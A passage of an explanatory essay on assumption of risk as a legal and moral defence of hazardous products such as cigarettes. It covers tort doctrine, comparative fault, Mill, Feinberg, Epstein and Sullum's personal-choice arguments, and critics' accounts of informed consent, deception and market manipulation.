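# Consumer choice and assumption of risk as defences of hazardous products

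## What assumption of risk means in law and in morals

Assumption of risk is a defence in tort law, which decides when one person must pay for harm to another. The defendant argues that the injured person knew of the danger and accepted it, and so should recover nothing, or less than the full loss. American courts developed the defence in the nineteenth century, in suits by injured workers. Makers of cigarettes, food, alcohol, gambling products, social media and AI chatbots have since made a similar argument, that people who knowingly use a risky product should bear its harms.

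Assumption of risk has a legal and a moral form. The legal form is a defence that a judge or jury applies to one plaintiff and one injury. The moral form is the personal-choice argument, which holds that an informed adult who decides to use a product is responsible for the resulting harm. Companies make the moral argument to legislators and the public as well as to juries, and they use it to oppose taxes and bans, where there is no lawsuit. Both forms assume a willing user, but they have different tests.

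### What an injured user has to prove

A seller needs a defence only if the user has a claim. Apart from suits over broken promises about the goods, American law offers an injured user two main routes. One is negligence, where the user argues that the seller failed to take reasonable care. The other is strict liability, whose classic statement is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). The Restatements are a series in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the case law as rules. Section 402A, reprinted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, makes a commercial seller liable for harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took every possible care, and even if the user bought the product from someone else.

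Much then depends on the meaning of "defective". The American Law Institute's third *Restatement* (1997) divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have done so, provided in each case that the omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. A cigarette that causes cancer has usually left the factory as its maker intended, so a smoker's suit has to rely on design or warnings.

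### The willing rider

The defence rests on an idea much older than product law, expressed in the Latin maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which holds that a willing person suffers no wrong. Its best-known American application is *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), which appears in CALI's *Plaintiff's Conduct*, a chapter of a torts casebook. A young man stepped on to the Flopper, a moving, sloping belt at Coney Island, fell, and broke a kneecap. Benjamin Cardozo, chief judge of New York's highest court, ruled against him, writing that "the timorous may stay at home." He reasoned that the man's party had watched other riders tumble before joining in, that the ride's name was fair warning, and that the ride would have been no fun without the risk of a fall.

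Cardozo also limited the ruling. A rider accepts the dangers of the sport "so far as they are obvious and necessary", and he said he would have seen the case differently if the danger had been hidden, or so serious that riders would expect the park to have guarded against it. The plaintiff testified that he had landed on bare wood where there should have been padding. If so, Cardozo wrote, the equipment had a defect that was not obvious, but the jury had not heard the case on that theory.

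Earlier courts were much less careful about what counts as willing. Simons (2002), in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, recounts *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co.* (1900), in which a Massachusetts worker complained that hatchets might fall from a rack. His employer told him to use the racks or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and the court held that he had accepted the danger. Some early courts applied the defence even when the worker did not know of the risk, so long as he should have known. Courts later narrowed the defence by requiring that the plaintiff actually knew of the specific risk the defendant had created, and by no longer treating every choice as voluntary.

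### Acceptance by contract and acceptance by conduct

Express assumption of risk is a contract in which one party agrees in advance not to sue. Peter Boyce, a student at Gonzaga University in Washington State, signed such a release before a scuba course and died during a deep dive in 1988. His mother sued, and in *Boyce v. West* (1993), another case in the CALI chapter, the court enforced the release. Washington courts strike down releases that affect the public interest, which they judge by six factors. These include whether the service is a practical necessity for some people, whether the provider has a decisive bargaining advantage, and whether customers could pay a little more to keep their protection against negligence. The court found none of the factors in a scuba class. The same questions arise with terms of service, the contracts that far more people accept when they open accounts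 with online services.

A written waiver can also cover more risks than a person accepts through conduct. As Simons notes, a member who signs a health club's waiver may lose the right to sue over a hazard she had never heard of. But a court that infers acceptance from conduct requires that she knew of the particular risk.

Implied assumption of risk, the second route, has two forms, and the difference between them decides many cases. In the primary form, the defendant had no duty to protect the plaintiff from the danger, or did not breach one. For example, a rink owner does no wrong to a skater who slips on ordinary ice. In the secondary form, the defendant was careless, and the plaintiff knew it and went ahead. In the standard illustration, *Meistrich v. Casino Arena Attractions* (New Jersey, 1959), there was evidence that a rink had made its ice too hard and slippery, and a skater noticed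 this, kept skating and fell. A cigarette maker using the primary form argues that it does no wrong by selling ordinary cigarettes to people who know the dangers. A maker using the secondary form argues that, even if it did wrong, the smoker saw the danger and carried on.

For a long time courts had little reason to separate primary from secondary assumption of risk, because the plaintiff lost either way. The Supreme Court of California's *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a suit over a finger lost after a game of touch football, explains why that changed. California had adopted comparative fault, which divides damages between the parties by their shares of blame, on the principle that "the extent of fault should govern the extent of liability". The court held that primary assumption of risk remains a complete bar to recovery, since a defendant who breached no duty has no fault to compare. It treated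 secondary assumption of risk as part of the comparison of fault.

### One loss under four rules

Suppose a user suffers a $1,000,000 loss, and a jury assigns 80% of the fault to the user and 20% to the maker.

Under contributory negligence, the older rule, any carelessness by the plaintiff bars the claim, so the user gets nothing, as would a user only 1% at fault. Traditional assumption of risk also bars the whole claim, without dividing fault into percentages. Under pure comparative fault, the user collects the maker's share, $200,000. Most states use a modified version, which reduces the award in the same way but bars recovery once the plaintiff's share of the fault reaches a threshold, either 50% or 51%. At 80%, the user recovers nothing under either threshold.

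| Rule | User 20% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 80% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence (complete bar) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault | $800,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Modified, bar at 50% | $800,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Modified, bar at 51% | $800,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

The same injury, with the same division of blame, can therefore bring very different damages in neighbouring states. Best's *Impediments to Reasonable Tort Reform* (2007) describes a wave of reform a generation earlier that cut the number of contributory negligence states from forty-four to seven. Best writes that almost all scholars favoured pure comparative fault, but most states adopted the modified form. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart updated in June 2026, lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina,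 Virginia and the District of Columbia as keeping contributory negligence. It counts ten states with pure comparative fault, ten that bar recovery at 50% fault and twenty-five that bar it at 51%, while South Dakota has its own rule.

States still change these rules. Louisiana had the pure rule until the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025) introduced a 51% bar from 1 January 2026. The user in the example would have received $200,000 for an accident there in December 2025 but nothing for one a month later. In Michigan, a plaintiff past the threshold loses damages for pain and suffering but keeps a reduced award for economic loss, so if $400,000 of the million were medical bills and lost wages, the user would still collect $80,000. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer also caution that some states do not apply their general rule to product cases, so the table shows how the rules work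 but gives only a first guess at what a particular smoker or gambler would receive.

The jury's 80% also obscures a difficulty for the seller. Where courts have merged secondary assumption of risk into comparative fault, a plaintiff's knowing choice normally reduces the award only if the choice was unreasonable. An unusually talented skater who reasonably decided that he could manage the hard ice would recover everything. (A few courts let juries reduce damages for reasonable choices as well, and *Knight* left that possibility open in California.) A company therefore has to argue that the customer's decision to use its product was unreasonable. Schwartz notes in *Cigarette Litigation's Offspring* that tobacco companies can say that smokers chose to smoke, but are hardly in a position to say that buying and smoking cigarettes is unreasonable. Merger thus removes the version of the defence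 that suits a seller best, in which the customer made a sensible adult choice and must accept the consequences.

### Dangers that everyone knows

The common-knowledge rule may let a seller win before any question about the particular user comes up, because it relieves the seller of the duty to warn of, or answer for, dangers that ordinary people already know. Its most influential wording is in comment i, an explanatory note to section 402A, which treats a product as unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with the community's common knowledge would expect. Sugar, for example, is not defective merely because it is deadly to diabetics. Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes some people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is. Good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous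 "merely because the effects of smoking may be harmful", though tobacco containing something like marijuana may be. Cholesterol does not make butter unreasonably dangerous, but contamination with poisonous fish oil does.

Comment i differs from assumption of risk in whose knowledge counts. In an implied assumption of risk case, the defendant has to show that this plaintiff knew of the danger. Under comment i, the test is what the ordinary buyer knows, and it is used to decide whether the product was defective, which the plaintiff has to prove. Someone who had never heard that cigarettes cause disease could therefore lose under comment i without having accepted the risk.

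The origin of the tobacco example is disputed. Glantz (2012), in *New paper showing how the tobacco companies manipulated the American Law Institute*, summarises his research with Elizabeth Laposata and Richard Barnes in the industry's once-secret files. They concluded that tobacco companies had quietly influenced the Restatements through lawyers and their trade association, and that courts should not apply the Restatements' principles in smokers' suits. Keith Hylton, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, accepted that the drafting process is open to lobbying but doubted that lobbying explains this passage. He argues that William Prosser, who led the drafting, could have reached the tobacco example honestly, because section 402A measured products by consumers' expectations and by the mid-1960s people expected cigarettes to be dangerous. Hylton's explanation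 fits the text well, since the same reasoning is applied to whiskey and butter, but the two accounts could both be true, because lobbyists could have pressed for a conclusion that Prosser would have reached anyway. Hylton adds that a Restatement is not itself law, and that most courts now judge designs by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness.

Some legislatures did make it law. Under the Texas Legislature's *Inherently Unsafe Products* provision, makers and sellers are not liable for common consumer products that ordinary consumers know to be unsafe. The statute lists the sugar, castor oil, alcohol, tobacco and butter of comment i, adds oysters, and does not bar claims over manufacturing defects. The third *Restatement* reports that, without proof of a specific defect, courts have not held sellers liable for whole categories of widely used products such as alcohol, and have generally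 thought that question better left to legislatures and agencies. These rules did not settle how much the words "good tobacco" protect a cigarette that its maker could have designed differently. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued in a brief in *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds* that the example does not stop a court from finding a company's cigarettes unreasonably dangerous. Wider litigation over smokers' choice continued in American courts for decades.

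### Winning in court and being right

The employer in *Lamson* had a good legal defence but a poor moral one, because a man who must choose between working near a rack of loose hatchets and losing his wages has hardly made the danger his own responsibility. Similarly, the ignorant smoker loses under comment i although he never made an informed choice. The talented skater's case is the reverse. He knew about the ice and freely stayed on it, so a firm believer in personal choice could say that the fall was his own responsibility, but under merger he recovers in full.

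A harder case, which Simons takes from the Florida opinion *Blackburn v. Dorta* (1977), is the parent who runs into a burning home. The court imagined a tenant hurt while rescuing a child from a fire in a house that the landlord's negligence had made highly flammable. The tenant knew the danger and chose to face it, so the pure doctrine would bar any claim, a result that the court rejected. The second *Restatement* avoids that result by treating such a rescue as involuntary when the defendant's wrong left no reasonable alternative. Simons calls this approach "intellectually dishonest". He grants that a parent who rushes in on impulse may not be acting fully voluntarily, but the rule also covers rescuers who had time to think, and a reasonable decision to go in is still a choice. He would ask instead what the injured person wanted. A passenger who urges the driver to speed prefers the dangerous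 ride to the safe one that the driver could have given, and so has little to complain of. Someone who accepts a danger only because the defendant offered nothing safer has not agreed to it in the same way. Simons does not extend the test to strict liability, but it is easy to adapt to products by asking whether the user wanted the dangerous version or would have taken a safer one if the maker had sold it.

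The moral claim therefore requires valid consent, which is more than a knowing act. The person must be informed about the risk, act voluntarily, and have the capacity to decide, which young children lack. People disagree about how much information or freedom is enough, and critics of these industries have built separate arguments on each condition.

Even consent that meets all three covers only some risks. The rider on the Flopper accepted the risk of a fall, but not the risk of missing padding that he had no way of knowing about. Consent also covers only certain people. Comment i measures danger by what the ordinary purchaser expects, and a release waives the claims of the person who signs it. A non-user, someone exposed to a product's risk who neither bought nor used it, has done nothing that either rule could treat as acceptance. Even if a smoker's informed choice defeats the smoker's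 own claim, it does not defeat a claim by a colleague who breathes the smoke.

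## The view that informed buyers bear the risk

Defenders of the personal-choice argument hold that an adult who knows a product is dangerous, wants it anyway, and endangers nobody else by using it should bear the loss if it injures them. In their view, the injury gives the state no reason to ban the product and a court no reason to make the seller pay. Some defenders appeal mainly to the user's autonomy, others to fairness between buyers or to the economics of prices.

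### Whose decision it is

The usual starting point is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Others may reason or plead with a person for his own good, but may not force him: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill based this on utility in a broad sense, not on abstract right. He thought that people gain more by letting each other live as they see fit than by compelling each other. In the last chapter he added that a voluntary choice is evidence that the chosen thing is desirable, or at least endurable, to the chooser. Where harm is possible but not certain, he wrote, only the person himself can judge whether he has enough reason to take the risk.

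The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the idea its fullest modern treatment in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* summarises his position as the view that harm or danger to the chooser from a sufficiently voluntary choice is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. This gives defenders of hazardous products a stronger argument than Mill's. If research showed that people judge some product badly, a utilitarian would have to reconsider leaving the choice to them, but someone who believes in personal sovereignty could reply that people have a right to choose badly.

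Neither philosopher's principle settles who should pay for an injury, because both concern compulsion, and awarding damages to one smoker does not stop anyone from smoking. Mill even called trade "a social act" that society may regulate, and held that a law which makes goods hard to get infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. A cigarette maker therefore needs the further premise that people are responsible for the results of their own decisions. On this view, someone who was free to decide whether a pleasure was worth its danger, and who had the pleasure, cannot make others pay for the harm. Defenders argue that a court that compensates him anyway treats a competent adult as incompetent, because it implies that the choice was not really his or that he was not fit to make it.

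Gerald Dworkin, who accepted some paternalism, gave examples in *Paternalism* of rules that people justify on paternalistic grounds. One bars assumption of risk as a defence, and another prevents people from selling themselves into permanent servitude.

Defenders also base the defence on contract. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, treats both signed waivers and implied acceptance of a risk as applications of contract. On this view, a court that sets the defence aside is rewriting a bargain. Richard Epstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, made this complaint in *The Risks of Risk/Utility* (1987) about the test that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. He objected that it was no longer enough for a maker to tell customers of a hazard, and that courts had begun to "go behind the consent of consumers" and reconstruct old decisions with expert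 witnesses. He thought that people whose own welfare depended on a choice would usually make it better than a court judging it years later.

Epstein preferred two simple rules. A seller would ordinarily not be liable for a patent defect, one the buyer can see, but would be liable for a latent, or hidden, defect that caused harm in ordinary use. These rules confine liability to cases where the seller knew more than the buyer and the buyer did nothing wrong. He conceded that they would sometimes give the wrong answer, but thought they were cheap to apply and usually right. He also asked where the balancing test would stop, since a court that can use it to redesign a machine tool could also use it to decide whether anyone should sell convertibles or alcohol at all.

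### Careful buyers and careless ones

Epstein had made the fairness argument a decade earlier. In *Products Liability* (1977), written while he was a consultant to an insurance trade association, he complained of a "dual standard" in the courts. A speeding driver had to pay for injuring someone else but might recover in full from the car's manufacturer for injuring himself. A passenger who left his seat belt undone could collect for an injury the belt would have prevented. A plaintiff burned by throwing perfume on a lighted candle could recover because nobody had warned that perfume was flammable.

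The money for such awards comes largely from other customers, through higher prices. Makers generally cannot tell at the time of sale who will wear a seat belt, so careful buyers pay as much as careless ones. Defenders of this view think this is unfair even if the total cost is small, because careful buyers are charged for a harm they did what was needed to avoid.

The fairness argument can also count against smokers if taxpayers cover their medical bills. Epstein (1997), in *Tobacco revisited*, accepted the point and proposed higher Medicare premiums for smokers, so that the people who take the risk pay for it. The journalist Jacob Sullum, whose defence of smokers appears below, replied in *Myth Communication* (1999) that the subsidy is at fault, since a government that pays for everyone's illnesses could use the same reasoning to control drinking, overeating or dangerous sports. He also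 cited a 1994 estimate by the economist W. Kip Viscusi that smokers on balance save society money, even before counting cigarette taxes. The main reason is that smokers tend to die earlier, so others spend less on them in old age.

### What $10 a unit buys

Suppose a company sells 1,000,000 units of a product, and ten buyers suffer injuries that cost them $1,000,000 each. If the company had to pay for these losses, which total $10,000,000, it would need to add $10 to the price of each unit. In effect, every buyer would pay a $10 premium for insurance against a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1,000,000.

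Suppose a product costs $50 to make and sell. Without liability, an informed buyer pays $50 and bears an expected loss of $10. With full liability, she pays $60 and bears no loss, so the product costs her $60 on average either way. The company also has a reason to make the product safer even without liability. If a $4 guard would halve the number of injuries, it would save each buyer an expected $5. Informed buyers would therefore pay the extra $4, and a company that left the guard off would lose them to a rival. Epstein relied on the same market pressure when he argued that an obvious danger makes a product harder to sell.

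According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that firms should be liable only for harm to third parties. Buyers will pay less for a product the more harm they expect it to cause them, so the firm already bears the cost of that harm through a lower price.

So far neither rule has an advantage. The case against liability is that it makes buyers pay for insurance that is poor value. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) give three reasons. Many accident victims already have insurance for some or all of their losses. Damages for pain and suffering force people to buy cover for a loss they ordinarily do not want to insure. And moving a dollar to a victim through the liability system takes, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. At that rate, paying victims $10 per unit sold costs more than $20 per unit in total. If $600,000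 of each $1,000,000 award were for pain and suffering, $6 of the $10 would pay for cover that most buyers would have declined.

The calculation looks worse for careful buyers. Suppose that half the customers are careless and suffer nine of the ten injuries. A careless buyer has an expected loss of $18 and a careful one an expected loss of $2, but both pay the same extra $10, so the careful buyer pays $8 towards other people's accidents. If the product is worth $55 to her, she gains by buying it at $50 and bearing her own $2 risk, but she will not buy it at $60. Mill, writing about taxes meant to discourage drinking, called every increase in cost a prohibition for people who cannot afford the higher price.

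Safety features that buyers do not want can also leave people less safe. Epstein pointed out that a very safe ladder helps nobody if it is so expensive that a homeowner does not buy it and climbs on a table instead.

This arithmetic assumes that buyers know the risk. If they think their expected loss is $1 when it is really $10, some will pay $50 for a product that is worth only $52 to them and really costs them $60. They will also value the $4 guard at 50 cents, so no company will gain by fitting it. In that case, the economic argument supports liability, or at least disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell conclude only that product liability is often unwarranted, especially where market forces and regulation are relatively strong.

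### Sullum's defence of smokers

Sullum, an editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, has repeatedly applied these ideas to cigarettes. He accepts that smoking causes disease and tends to shorten life, but complains that anti-smoking campaigners count only the harms. In *The Costs and Benefits of Smoking*, a talk at a Cato Institute seminar, he argued that smokers must get something from cigarettes, because they pay for them and keep smoking despite the hazards. He acknowledged that this follows only if smokers are well informed and rational. He said the Environmental Protection Agency had conceded the same point but left the pleasure of smoking out of its estimate of the cost of a nationwide indoor smoking ban.

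Sullum argued that a smoker who pays his own medical bills, directly or through insurance priced for the risk, has already weighed them against the pleasure of smoking. He concluded that if a tax makes such a smoker quit, it leaves him worse off, even though it improves his health. Sullum does not smoke, but he goes bungee-jumping, and he asked only that other people tolerate his tastes as he tolerates theirs.

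Pierre Lemieux noted in a review of *For Your Own Good*, Sullum's 1998 book on the anti-smoking movement, that tobacco companies had nothing to do with its publication. Epstein, by contrast, had advised Philip Morris on its defence strategy for nearly 13 years, which he disclosed when he wrote in 1997 that smokers should own up to the consequences of their actions and that the industry's liability for their illnesses should be zero.

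Sullum took much of his evidence from Viscusi's book *Smoking: Making the Risky Decision*, which he reviewed in *Up in Smoke*. Viscusi had data on workers in Oregon as well as surveys in which smokers overestimated the dangers of smoking. Employers usually have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, and Viscusi found that smokers accepted much less extra pay than non-smokers did. Smokers who did not wear seat belts were even more willing to take hazardous work. He concluded that smokers have a consistent taste for risk, and that smoking is only one expression of it. This finding counts against the idea that nicotine alone explains why people smoke. It is weaker evidence that smokers choose well, since people who are impulsive or have few good jobs to pick from could show the same pattern.

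### Imperfect knowledge, advertising and addiction

Critics say that no buyer is ever fully informed. Epstein agrees that people's information about their own situations is "highly imperfect", but argues that the state usually knows even less, so the buyer's ignorance does not by itself make a court the better judge. Feinberg requires only that a choice be voluntary enough, and an ordinary purchase can meet that standard. Where buyers know too little, defenders of this view would give them more information. Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison without infringing liberty, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. Viscusi wanted the government to publish the relative hazards of different cigarette brands and to encourage competition to make safer ones. His aim, as quoted in Sullum's review, was "a society with informed risk-taking decisions" rather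 than a smoke-free one.

Sullum answered the charge that advertising creates the desire for cigarettes by pointing out that people smoked for centuries before modern advertising, and that everyone sees the advertisements but only some people smoke. That proves little, since the same reasoning would show that smoking does not cause lung cancer, because some non-smokers get the disease and most smokers do not. His better point was that nobody had measured how many people smoke because of advertising. He quoted the surgeon general's concession, in a 1989 report, that no rigorous study had settled whether advertising raises consumption. He granted that an advertisement might persuade an ambivalent teenager to smoke, but he distinguished persuasion from coercion and thought bad persuasion should be answered with information and satire.

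Defenders of this view treat addiction as a difficulty in changing one's mind. Viscusi compared quitting smoking with leaving a marriage, a profession or a city, since those choices can also be hard to reverse without having been mistakes. He did not take at face value the polls in which most smokers say they want to quit, because almost half the residents of Los Angeles said they wanted to move away but stayed. Sullum adds that about as many Americans had quit as still smoked, and that some 90% of those who quit did so without formal treatment. But Viscusi also asked whether a 20-year-old smoker can foresee how much he will value his health when he is older, and the comparison with marriage does not resolve that question.

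### Limits that its defenders accept

The view protects the choices of competent adults who know what they are doing. Mill excluded children from his principle, along with anyone delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly. In his example, an official who sees someone about to step on to an unsafe bridge, and has no time to warn him, may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man knows of the danger and harm is not certain, the choice is his. Feinberg's rule, as *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes it, similarly lets the state prevent self-harm only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily, to find out whether it is.

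The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, maintains in *Tobacco Extortion Round 3* that an 18-year-old who chooses to smoke assumes the risk. But Sullum himself cites a finding that more than 70% of smokers smoked daily before they turned 18. For most smokers, then, the choice they made as adults was to keep smoking, so the argument depends on how free they were to stop.

Deception also defeats consent. Mill spoke of "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", and Epstein's rule on latent defects puts hidden dangers on the seller. *The Limitations of Tort Law as a Public Health Tool*, which defends assumption of risk, accepts that a buyer should recover if a food company passes off a sugary product as low in sugar. (A customer who knows that large fast-food meals are unhealthy has no such complaint, and a federal judge reasoned in much the same way when he dismissed an obesity suit against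 McDonald's in 2003.)

Sullum agrees that if tobacco companies had misled their customers about the dangers, it would be hard to call the decision to smoke informed. He and Epstein say the companies did not mislead them, because everyone already knew the dangers. In a 1999 *New York Times* article, Epstein stated this as a rule about fraud, that A cannot deceive B if B already knows the truth. The rule is sound, but it makes the defence of cigarettes depend on a factual claim about what smokers knew.

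Mill defended buyers' freedom more firmly than sellers'. He was unsure whether the law should tolerate people who make a living by encouraging what society considers an evil, and declined to say whether it should punish a gambling-house keeper but not the gambler. He opposed prohibition, and objected that closing pubs to keep workers from temptation treated them as children. But he called the liquor trade's interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justified restrictions on dealers.

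Finally, the argument covers only the buyer, who in the $10 example gets $10 off the price for accepting the risk. Other people can bear part of the risk without getting the discount. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* gives the example of a smoker who exposes the family at home, including any children, and notes that the legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky doubt that one can always separate consumers from third parties.

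## The view that consent counts only when informed, free and adult

Some critics of industries that sell hazardous products accept that a buyer's choice can relieve the seller of responsibility, but only if the seller can show that the buyer understood the danger, was free to refuse it, and had the maturity and capacity to decide. Mill, Epstein and Sullum accept much the same conditions in principle. The dispute is over how much each condition demands and what follows when one of them is not met.

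The political philosopher Robert Goodin applied this view to cigarettes in 1989, in an article, *The Ethics of Smoking*, and a short book, *No Smoking*. He granted that people who knowingly and freely accept a risk have no complaint when it harms them, but argued that smokers' acceptance usually does not meet this standard. A smoker can agree that smoking is dangerous without believing that he is in danger himself, and nicotine makes it hard to quit if he changes his mind. Most smokers also begin too young for the decision to bind them as adults. Goodin thought that even an adult's knowing choice to become addicted would not settle the matter, because we have no more reason to respect it than a choice to sell oneself into slavery. The comparison would fit a drug that nobody could quit better than it fits cigarettes, which, as Sullum notes, many smokers have given up.

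### A standard that rises with the stakes

Feinberg, whose defence of voluntary choice gives the personal-choice argument much of its strength, also argues in *Harm to Self* that a choice must be more voluntary when the possible harm is graver or more probable. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast believing it is strawberry, a friendly word is enough, but if he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, a bystander must stop him and find out whether he knows what it is. The choice must also be more voluntary when the harm is irrevocable, because nobody can later correct a mistake about whether he meant it.

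Feinberg counts the decision to start an addictive drug as irrevocable for practical purposes. He imagines that heroin is legal and considers several people who want to take it. One does not know that it is addictive, another believes he will be the exception, and another expects to level off at a safe dose. None of them chooses voluntarily enough. Someone who knows all the facts, can afford the drug and prefers a short, pleasant life comes much closer. Even he may fall short if he has only "a dim cognitive awareness" of the danger, and Feinberg suggests that he talk to advanced addicts. If he still wants the drug after that, his choice meets the standard.

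Like the rest of Feinberg's principle, the scale governs state interference, not compensation, though he does mention assumption of risk as one of the legal settings in which the required degree of voluntariness varies. If a smoker's choice is defective through no fault of the cigarette company, it is not obvious why the company should pay. Feinberg's remarks on misunderstandings supply part of the answer. He says the party less exposed to harm generally has the greater duty to make sure that the other has actually agreed, and that this duty grows with the possible harm. In his example, a doctor seeking organs for transplant mishears a patient's "You may bill me" as "You may kill me", and cannot excuse himself by pleading an honest mistake. A cigarette company risks much less from a misunderstanding than its customer does, so by the same reasoning most of the duty to prevent one falls on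 the company.

### What it takes to be informed

A smoker may know that smoking kills half of the people who keep it up and still expect to be in the other half, because her grandmother smoked until she was ninety or because she intends to stop at thirty. The law professors Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argue that people often underestimate their own risk in this way. They cite research in which 97% of consumers rated themselves average or better at avoiding accidents with bicycles or power mowers. For this reason, their *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999) criticised a study for the American Law Institute which had concluded that consumers tend to overestimate the small risks they hear about. Even if that is true of risks in general, people may still underestimate their own. Researchers disagree about how far smokers make this mistake.

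The same smoker might accept that she could develop emphysema without having any idea of what years of breathlessness are like. Feinberg's visit to the addicts is meant to provide that kind of understanding. Canadian law requires less than that, but more than a bare statement of danger. *Informed consent* discusses smokers' knowledge and quotes *Buchan v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, a 1986 Ontario decision. The decision requires manufacturers to explain clearly the nature and extent of a risk.

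A person can give informed consent to a risk without knowing whether the harm will occur, as when a New Yorker buys a house on the San Andreas Fault and accepts the risk of an earthquake. But Feinberg thinks the person should know how much is unknown. A patient has not given fully informed consent to a drug if the doctor explains every known side effect but does not say that its long-term effect on the kidneys is unstudied. Buyers of new products are often in this position, because the products have no long record of use. Feinberg also thinks that if someone takes a dangerous route to a goal without knowing of an equally convenient and safer one, his choice may not be voluntary enough until he hears of it. If he then still prefers the dangerous route, he may take it.

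Politicians and health advocates in New Zealand have argued over how much of this a government has to secure. David Seymour, an associate health minister, said that the state should ensure that people know the dangers of smoking and that it had already done so. The Public Health Communication Centre replied that very few smokers had made a considered decision, understood addiction or fully appreciated the risks when they started as teenagers. Both claims could be true, since a teenager can know that smoking is dangerous without having thought about what that means for her.

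### Void, withdrawn or discounted

A defect in consent can have three different results, as cases in the law of fraud illustrate. Suppose a swindler hands a man with poor eyesight a promissory note for $1,000 and tells him it is a receipt for a package. The man signs, but he never agreed to owe anybody money. His consent is void, and he can recover his money even from an innocent person who later acquires the note.

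Now suppose he knowingly signs the note to pay for shares in a company that does not exist. He has agreed to owe $1,000, though only because of a lie. He can withdraw his consent, but it stands until he does, and if the swindler cashes the note first, the note belongs to the new holder.

In other cases the mistake only weakens the consent. A buyer who had known what the seller concealed might still have bought the product, but reluctantly or at a lower price. Feinberg says that such a purchase is less voluntary in proportion to how much the false belief mattered to the buyer.

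Void consent is fairly easy to find in product cases. Someone who drinks whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil has accepted the risks of whiskey but not those of fusel oil. Withdrawal of consent is harder to apply, because a sick smoker cannot undo the harm by returning the cigarettes. At most, it means that the company may not rely on his acceptance of the risk for harm done before he learned the truth. If he keeps smoking afterwards, the company can argue that he has accepted the risk again, but this is fair only if he was able to stop.

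Consent can count for less when buyers underestimate their expected loss, as they do with the $50 product. A buyer who values the product at $52 would have refused it had she known its real cost. A buyer who values it at $75 would have bought it anyway, so her consent is nearly as good as if she had known. A buyer between these two would still have bought it but used it half as often. She accepted about half of the risk she ran, and a jury could reasonably leave her with about half of her loss.

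The result can depend on how one describes the purchase. A smoker who believed that filters made cigarettes safe could say that he agreed to smoke only safe cigarettes, and that his consent was therefore void. Feinberg warns against including too much in the description of what a person consented to, since any motive based on a false belief could then void the consent.

### When the seller caused the mistake

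Supporters of this view add that a seller who made a buyer's consent defective may not use that consent as a defence. Otherwise a company could lie about a danger and then defend itself by pointing to the purchases that resulted from the lie.

Feinberg discusses whether deception makes consent less voluntary, using a criminal case in which the courts used the language of assumption of risk. An undercover officer in Memphis took a job with Arthur Baldwin, who owned a topless bar, lived in his house for six months, and found cocaine there. The appeal judge held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches does not protect people who misplace their confidence in their associates. Feinberg compares Baldwin with a man whose visiting nephew finds suspicious powder in a cupboard and reluctantly reports it. Both men wrongly trusted a guest, but only Baldwin was the target of a planned deception.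 The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman held that the deception itself made Baldwin's consent less voluntary. Feinberg considers an alternative view, that the two mistakes may reduce voluntariness equally but courts should require more of it where there was fraud.

On either account, the source of a smoker's false belief matters. If two smokers think a brand is harmless, one because of a rumour and the other because of the maker's advertisements, the maker might be able to plead consent against the first but not the second. Advertisements can mislead without making false statements. In an example Feinberg borrows from the legal scholar Anthony Kronman, a house seller truthfully says that an exterminator has inspected the house every six months for ten years, but does not mention that the last inspection found termites.

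The usual reply is that deceived buyers have their own foolishness to blame. In 1703 Chief Justice Holt refused to treat a swindle as a crime, saying, "We are not to indict one for making a fool of another." Feinberg links this attitude to the old rule of contributory negligence. He says the law gave up Holt's attitude to fraud as firms grew larger and strangers' tricks more elaborate, until even prudent people could no longer protect themselves. Kronman adds that if buyers must guard against every deception, we could equally tell them to hire bodyguards in case someone makes them sign a contract at gunpoint.

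Even when a seller loses the defence of consent, a jury applying comparative fault can reduce the damages if the customer was careless in believing the advertisements. A stricter version of this view would deny the seller that reduction, on the ground that he was counting on the customer's carelessness.

### Hanson and Kysar on market manipulation

Epstein's rule about fraud seems to protect a company whose customers already knew the dangers, but it treats knowledge as something a customer either has or lacks. Hanson and Kysar argue that a seller can lower a customer's estimate of her own risk without changing her general knowledge of the dangers. They call this market manipulation, the use of people's predictable errors of judgment to influence what they perceive and buy.

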